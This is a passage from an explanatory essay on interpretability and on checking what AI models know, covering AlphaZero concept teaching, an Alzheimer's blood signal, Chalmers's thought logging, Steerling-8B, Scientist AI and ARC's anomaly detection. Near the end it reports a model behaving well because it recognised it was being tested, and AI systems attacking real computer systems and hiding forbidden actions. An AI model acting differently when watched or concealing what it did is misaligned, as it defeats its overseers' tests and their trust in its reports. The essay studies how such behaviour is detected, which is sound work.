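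That is encouraging, but the study tested only four players. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The study also compared the players only with their own earlier results, not with a group that studied other positions, so practice could explain part of the improvement. It doesn't show whether the players remembered the concepts months later or won more games with them.

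The players' answers also counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's strength is beyond doubt and players can test an idea against other strong opponents. But if researchers extracted a concept from a medical model and taught doctors to agree with the doses it recommended, the doctors' scores would go up even if the model was wrong. Researchers would have to track their patients' outcomes to find out whether the doctors had learned something true.

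People can also learn from a superhuman system without anyone looking inside it. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. According to Bau Lab's summary, the players made better decisions after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They also played more moves that no professional had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. The study has a far bigger sample than four grandmasters, but it doesn't identify which ideas the players picked up or prove that AlphaGo caused the change. Extracting a concept lets researchers say what people are supposed to have learned.

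### A signal in the blood

Researchers can also get ideas for what to measure from a scientific model. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and Prima Mente, which builds AI models of brain disease, reported on a model called Pleiades. It analyses fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, including chemical marks on the DNA. Prima Mente had used it to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it.

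The researchers examined what this prediction relied on and found that much of the signal came from the lengths of the fragments. They then built a much simpler classifier that used fragment lengths and no longer needed Pleiades. They tested it on a separate group of people and found the signal there too.

Such a test makes up for some of the weaknesses of interpretability. An attribution graph or a probe can misidentify what a model uses, and researchers may have no good way to find out. If Goodfire had misread Pleiades and fragment length were a poor sign of Alzheimer's, results from the new group of people could have shown that. Fragment length could also be a useful sign even if Pleiades had mainly relied on something else.

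The researchers confirmed that fragment length helps to predict Alzheimer's, but they did not establish why. The disease may change how cells die or how enzymes cut their DNA. Fragment length also depends on how a clinic handles blood. If a sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release longer pieces of DNA. A study that processed patients' samples more slowly than healthy volunteers' would therefore find a difference in fragment length that had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. The pneumonia classifier had the same kind of problem, because it identified hospitals instead of disease.

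Testing the signal on a second group of people guards against this only if their samples don't share the flaw. A stronger test would collect blood before anyone knows who has the disease, process every sample the same way, and see who is later diagnosed. A doctor would also want to know whether the signal separates Alzheimer's from other kinds of dementia, and whether it adds anything to existing blood tests.

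### Understanding, or only a reason to believe

A checked proof gives people an excellent reason to believe a theorem, but it doesn't by itself help them understand it. The grandmasters came closest to understanding, since they could use AlphaZero's ideas in positions they hadn't seen. The study didn't test whether they could explain those ideas, though. The Alzheimer's work falls in between. Researchers now know which property of the blood to measure, and can reason about it and test it without the model, but they don't know what produces it.

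Checking proofs is the easiest of the three to scale. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version of the Navier-Stokes argument. Further proofs mainly require more computing. People still have to read each statement and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. More computing is not enough to check a claim about a medicine's maximum dose, however, because the necessary measurements of patients are missing.

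Teaching is limited by experts' time and by what people can learn. The teachability filter discards any concept that a weaker program can't pick up from examples, on the assumption that a human couldn't either. It keeps the part of AlphaZero's knowledge closest to what people can already grasp, and for the rest, players can only observe that AlphaZero wins.

Testing signals in the world requires new data for each one. A model can produce a hundred candidate biomarkers in an afternoon, and if none of them is real, about five will pass a test at the usual 5 percent level. Researchers would have to test those again in other people, so the number of patients and laboratories limits how fast they can work. Interpretability can help them choose which signals to test first, for example by showing that one of them depends on which clinic drew the blood.

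## What a verifiably knowledgeable system would need

A model can propose a children's dose in minutes, while a trial to test it takes years. Until the trial is over, anyone deciding whether to use the dose has to ask what the claim rests on. To answer that question for any claim, and not only for a few well-studied prompts, people would need five things:

1. A readable record of what the system holds true. Examiners could use the record to predict what the system will do in a thousand new situations, such as whether it will flag a 50 mg prescription. They should do better than someone who has seen only its answers, including in languages and on subjects that nobody used to build the tool.
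2. An account of what caused each claim, complete enough to exclude rival accounts. Two teams could write accounts separately, look for prompts on which these predict different answers, and run them. Ten possible influences give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of keeping and removing them, and a good account should predict the answer for combinations that its authors never tried.
3. A link from those causes to reliable sources or methods. If the account is that the system copies doses from labels after comparing the product names, examiners could compare many such doses with the truth. They should include traps, such as labels for products with similar names.
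4. Known error rates for the tools. Someone could secretly plant answers with a bad basis among sound ones and count how many the examiners miss. If they miss none of 300, they can be 95 percent confident of missing fewer than one in 100 of that kind, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05.
5. Tools that stay accurate when training changes the model. Developers could train the model further, in one run even rewarding answers that the tools approve, and then repeat the test with newly planted cases.

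When few claims have a bad basis, even tools with fairly low error rates can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 claims in 1,000 have a bad basis, and the tools catch 90 percent of these but also flag 5 percent of the sound claims. They would flag 67 claims, 49 of them sound, and miss two claims with a bad basis. That is good enough for deciding which doses a pharmacist should look up, but not for deciding which claims to discard when nobody can look up the answer, because most of the discarded claims would be sound.

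Examiners couldn't directly measure how reliable the method is for the children's dose. They would have to argue that the system used the same method as in the checked cases and that the method still works for children.

### A log of what the system thinks

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the most direct proposal for a readable record in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that researchers should describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the maximum dose is 40 mg. A system can have different attitudes to it, such as believing it, giving it a probability, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument.

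Many interpretability tools find only concepts. If features for "maximum", "dose" and "40 mg" are active, the model may represent that the maximum dose is 40 mg, or that it isn't. Even if an examiner knew which of these the model represented, the model might only be working out what would follow if that were true.

Chalmers's goal is thought logging, in which a second system takes the full computational facts about a model and lists its most important attitudes over time. In an ideal log, each entry would also give the system's reasons (reason logging) and the internal mechanisms responsible (mechanism logging). For the nurse's question, it might look like this invented example:

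| Attitude | Proposition | Reason | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, probability 0.95 | The leaflet is for this medicine | The names match | Attention between the two names |
| Judgement, probability 0.9 | The maximum dose is 40 mg | The leaflet gives 40 | Attention from the answer to the leaflet |
| Goal | The nurse gets the maximum dose | The nurse asked for it | Not found |

Such a log would cover the first two requirements. It could not list everything the system believes, since a system that believes one proposition arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or letting people search the log. Search matters for recalled knowledge, which stays in the weights until a question makes it active.

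To write the log, someone needs a theory of content, which tells them what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. According to Chalmers, most such theories rely on one or both of two principles:

- Information: a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, for example during training. This is the idea behind probes.
- Use: a state represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. This is the idea behind interventions.

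The two can give different readings of the nurse's hint. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a user suggests 40 mg, and makes the model answer 40 mg and flag a 50 mg prescription. The log entry should be "the nurse thinks the maximum is 40 mg" if we go by the information the state carries, but "the maximum is 40 mg" if we go by how the model uses it. An examiner needs to tell these apart, just as with the human simulator and the honest reporter.

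Chalmers thinks a full theory will probably need both the information principle and the use principle. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open. No complete theory exists, and Chalmers concedes that one may not be possible, though a partial theory for certain systems or attitudes might be enough. Content may also depend on the outside world. If different medicines have the same name in two countries, a model's activations could be identical for both, and the log would need to include where the nurse works to show which medicine the claim is about.

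Current tools can produce only fragments of a thought log. Researchers have edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when a prompt began by describing a tower in Rome, the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower, so it is unclear what a log should record. Chalmers also describes a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues that finds whole propositions. Its probes detect names, countries, and which name the model has connected with which country, giving results such as "Greg lives in Italy". A version for medicines and doses seems feasible, but someone has to decide in advance which kinds of things to look for, whereas thought logging would have to find propositions that nobody expected.

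### Models designed to be readable

Developers could train a model to be readable from the start instead of interpreting it after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model that Guide Labs built this way, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They argue that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing makes a model's internal states match the concepts that an examiner later looks for.

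To build a list of concepts, the researchers had a language model tag 44 million short passages with topics, purposes and styles. They merged the resulting tags, about 500 million in all, into more than 33,000 concepts, then trained an annotator to label the whole training text. The labels are rough, since the researchers counted a label as correct if the concept was at least minimally present in the passage.

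Steerling has an extra module just before its output layer, which splits the model's internal state into three parts:

- The known part consists of the labelled concepts, such as a medical topic or a formal tone.
- The unknown part consists of patterns that the model learns without labels, for information that the known concepts miss. Training pushes it to differ from the known part.
- The residual is whatever is left over. Training penalises it, because otherwise the model could send most of its information through the residual and leave the concepts with nothing to do.

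The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of a possible next token $y$ is exactly the sum of the contributions:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y).$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the residual's contribution. If "dosage" contributes 1.8 to a score of 5.0 for "40", removing that concept at this point lowers the score to 3.2. An attribution graph can only estimate such effects, because it describes an imitation of the model.

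Removing words from the prompt is also a better test in Steerling than in most models, because Steerling is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in hidden tokens. When an examiner hides the leaflet's figure to see whether the answer changes, the input resembles the model's training data, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of unusual text.

Making a model readable in this way reduces its efficiency only slightly. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the loss didn't grow with scale. Steerling itself scored within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That comparison can't isolate the effect of readability, because the models also differed in training. The module makes up 4 percent of Steerling's 8 billion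 weights, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would make up under 1 percent in the largest models.

The module reveals less than an examiner needs. Its concepts are topics, purposes and styles, so a large contribution from "dosage" doesn't show whether the model recalled the figure or took it from the nurse. The sum is exact only for the last step, and most of the computation, including whatever activated "dosage", happens earlier in an ordinary transformer. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. The concepts could look much the same whether the model recalled the dose or recognised only the medicine's name.

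A concept can also carry hidden information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that encodes gender as well. Changing it would have exactly the predicted effect on the output, but its label would mislead readers. In the dose case, "dosage" might also encode that the nurse had suggested a figure.

Steerling can also return training passages related to an answer, ranked by how similar the model's internal representations of the passage and the answer are. Madsen and colleagues write that this measures similarity, not causation, which influence functions at least try to estimate. Steerling's search could return the official label even if the model had learned the figure from a forum.

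### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a different kind of system in 2025. Their Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing what the theories predict:

$$P(A \mid D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(A \mid T).$$

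$D$ is the data, $T$ is a theory and $A$ is a possible answer. If a hundred websites give a maximum dose of 40 mg, the data records that they give this figure, not that the figure is correct. One theory might be that they all copied the official label, which would make 40 mg certainly right. Another might be that they copied a forum post whose author guessed, which would give 40 mg a 10 percent chance of being right. If the system considers the first theory 70 percent likely and the second 30 percent, it gives 40 mg a probability of $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.73$.

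From an answer in this form, the nurse would learn what the claim depends on and that checking the label would settle it. The main objection is that nobody can add up all possible theories, so a neural network has to estimate the probabilities. That network could learn what an evaluator would consider likely, and the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues also covers systems without goals. The network could also display theories that it did not rely on to produce its answer. Bengio and colleagues hope that more computing will bring the estimates closer to the correct probabilities. Examiners could confirm this where they know the answers, but elsewhere they would still have to look inside the network.

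### Answers given for the usual reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues' organisation, plans to use mechanistic anomaly detection to check a model's answers without anyone having to understand the model's internal workings. Researchers first collect cases in which they trust the model's answers. A program then searches for an explanation of the model's behaviour in those cases. When the model answers a new question, the program checks whether the same explanation accounts for the new answer and flags the answer if it doesn't.

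In ARC's example of the diamond in the vault, the predictor normally forecasts a video of a diamond because it represents a diamond in the room. If it forecasts the same video because someone has tampered with the camera, that explanation no longer holds. The explanation could be too long for a person to read, provided a program can apply it. The plan is therefore attractive for claims that go beyond human concepts, since thought logging would have to put those claims into words.

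The main objection is that nobody knows how to find such explanations for a large model, or whether they would always separate good reasons from bad ones. A test for prime numbers illustrates the second problem. If $n$ is prime, then $a^n - a$ is divisible by $n$ for every whole number $a$. But this is also true of 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$. A program that uses this test goes through the same steps for 561 as for a prime, so an alarm that monitored only those steps would not go off. Mathematicians have better tests for primes, but there may be no equivalent for the contents of a neural network.

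A model's usual reason for an answer can also be a bad one. If a model copies doses from labels without comparing product names, and every label in the trusted cases happened to be for the right product, careless copying is its normal behaviour, and copying from a look-alike label would not set off the alarm. But a real discovery might set it off because the model had never reasoned that way before. Researchers would have to adjust how closely a new answer must match the old explanation, using planted cases to measure the errors at each setting.

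### What the laboratories expect

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The long-term aim was a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie, as well as a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Amodei would bet strongly that a sophisticated and reliable version would exist within 5 to 10 years, but he feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive first.

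A scan of this kind would examine a model's tendencies, which is easier than finding the basis of each claim. It might show that a model often gives in to users. The nurse would then know to leave out the hint, but still wouldn't know whether the 40 mg answer had depended on it.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely, according to its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Tools that break activations into features still had large errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts often compensated, which made the results hard to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of reasoning and tool calls, which are much harder to trace than a single answer. The team also saw no sign that readable models would become cheap enough for the most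 advanced systems. Steerling is evidence against that last point, though at a much smaller scale.

The team's example of success needed very little understanding of the model. In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving altogether, partly because it recognised it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented being in a test, and subtracted that direction. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

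In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, reports that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but did worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. An examiner who suspects that the 40 mg came from the nurse's hint can therefore start with the simplest method, while one who has no idea where it came from may find sparse autoencoders more useful. According to the podcaster Wiblin, Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

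The team now measures its progress on tasks with a known answer, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. This works like planting answers with a bad basis, so the pragmatic approach may supply error rates sooner than the ambitious one, though it is less likely to supply complete accounts of individual claims. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely say in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work this way. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps. Both could be right here, since a nurse would benefit from a modest tool now, while a tool that excludes every rival account may need a theory that nobody has yet.

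Anthropic's team has also shifted from trying to fully understand models towards near-term safety work. Lindsey explained why in December 2026. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was thinking when it acted.

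In such an investigation, people look for the cause of one action, much as an examiner looks for the cause of one claim, so experience with incidents could improve the tools for tracing claims. But investigators can spend weeks on one serious incident, while a chatbot answers millions of questions a day. Even with very good methods, developers could apply those that take the most time or compute only to a small sample of answers or to answers that a faster, simpler probe had flagged.

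### Do people meet these requirements?

Nobody can produce a log of a doctor's thoughts. As Chalmers notes, people can read each other's beliefs only piecemeal, mostly from behaviour. People are also poor at reporting why they did something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. About 40 percent chose the pair furthest to the right and 12 percent the one furthest to the left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

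These requirements are for checking knowledge, not having it. If doctors can know things without meeting them, it would be odd to insist that an AI system can't. A model could know the right dose of a medicine on good grounds even if nobody could confirm that it did.

People also trust doctors for reasons that don't fully carry over to AI models. Doctors have passed exams designed for human minds, and a person who can explain a difficult case usually understands the easy ones. This is less often true of models. Different doctors tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion often helps, whereas asking the same model again may only repeat its error. If a thousand hospitals use a model that has the wrong dose for one medicine, they may all make the same mistake at once.

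Examiners can test a model in ways they can't test a doctor. They can ask it the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, change one word in a leaflet it is given each time, and alter its internal states. For routine questions with known answers, such tests and a good track record could justify about as much trust as people place in a competent colleague, even without a readable record of everything the model holds true.

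Human experts have to provide more support for a claim when it goes beyond what others know. A pharmacologist who proposed a new children's dose would have to publish the measurements and calculations behind it, and other researchers would try to find mistakes. They wouldn't need to examine the pharmacologist's brain, because the argument has to be sound regardless of how the pharmacologist arrived at it. An AI system could meet the same standard by producing an argument that people can check at every step, such as a proof in Lean. Its internal states matter most when it can't do this, for instance when it estimates how fast children clear a medicine but can't cite a measurement to support the figure.
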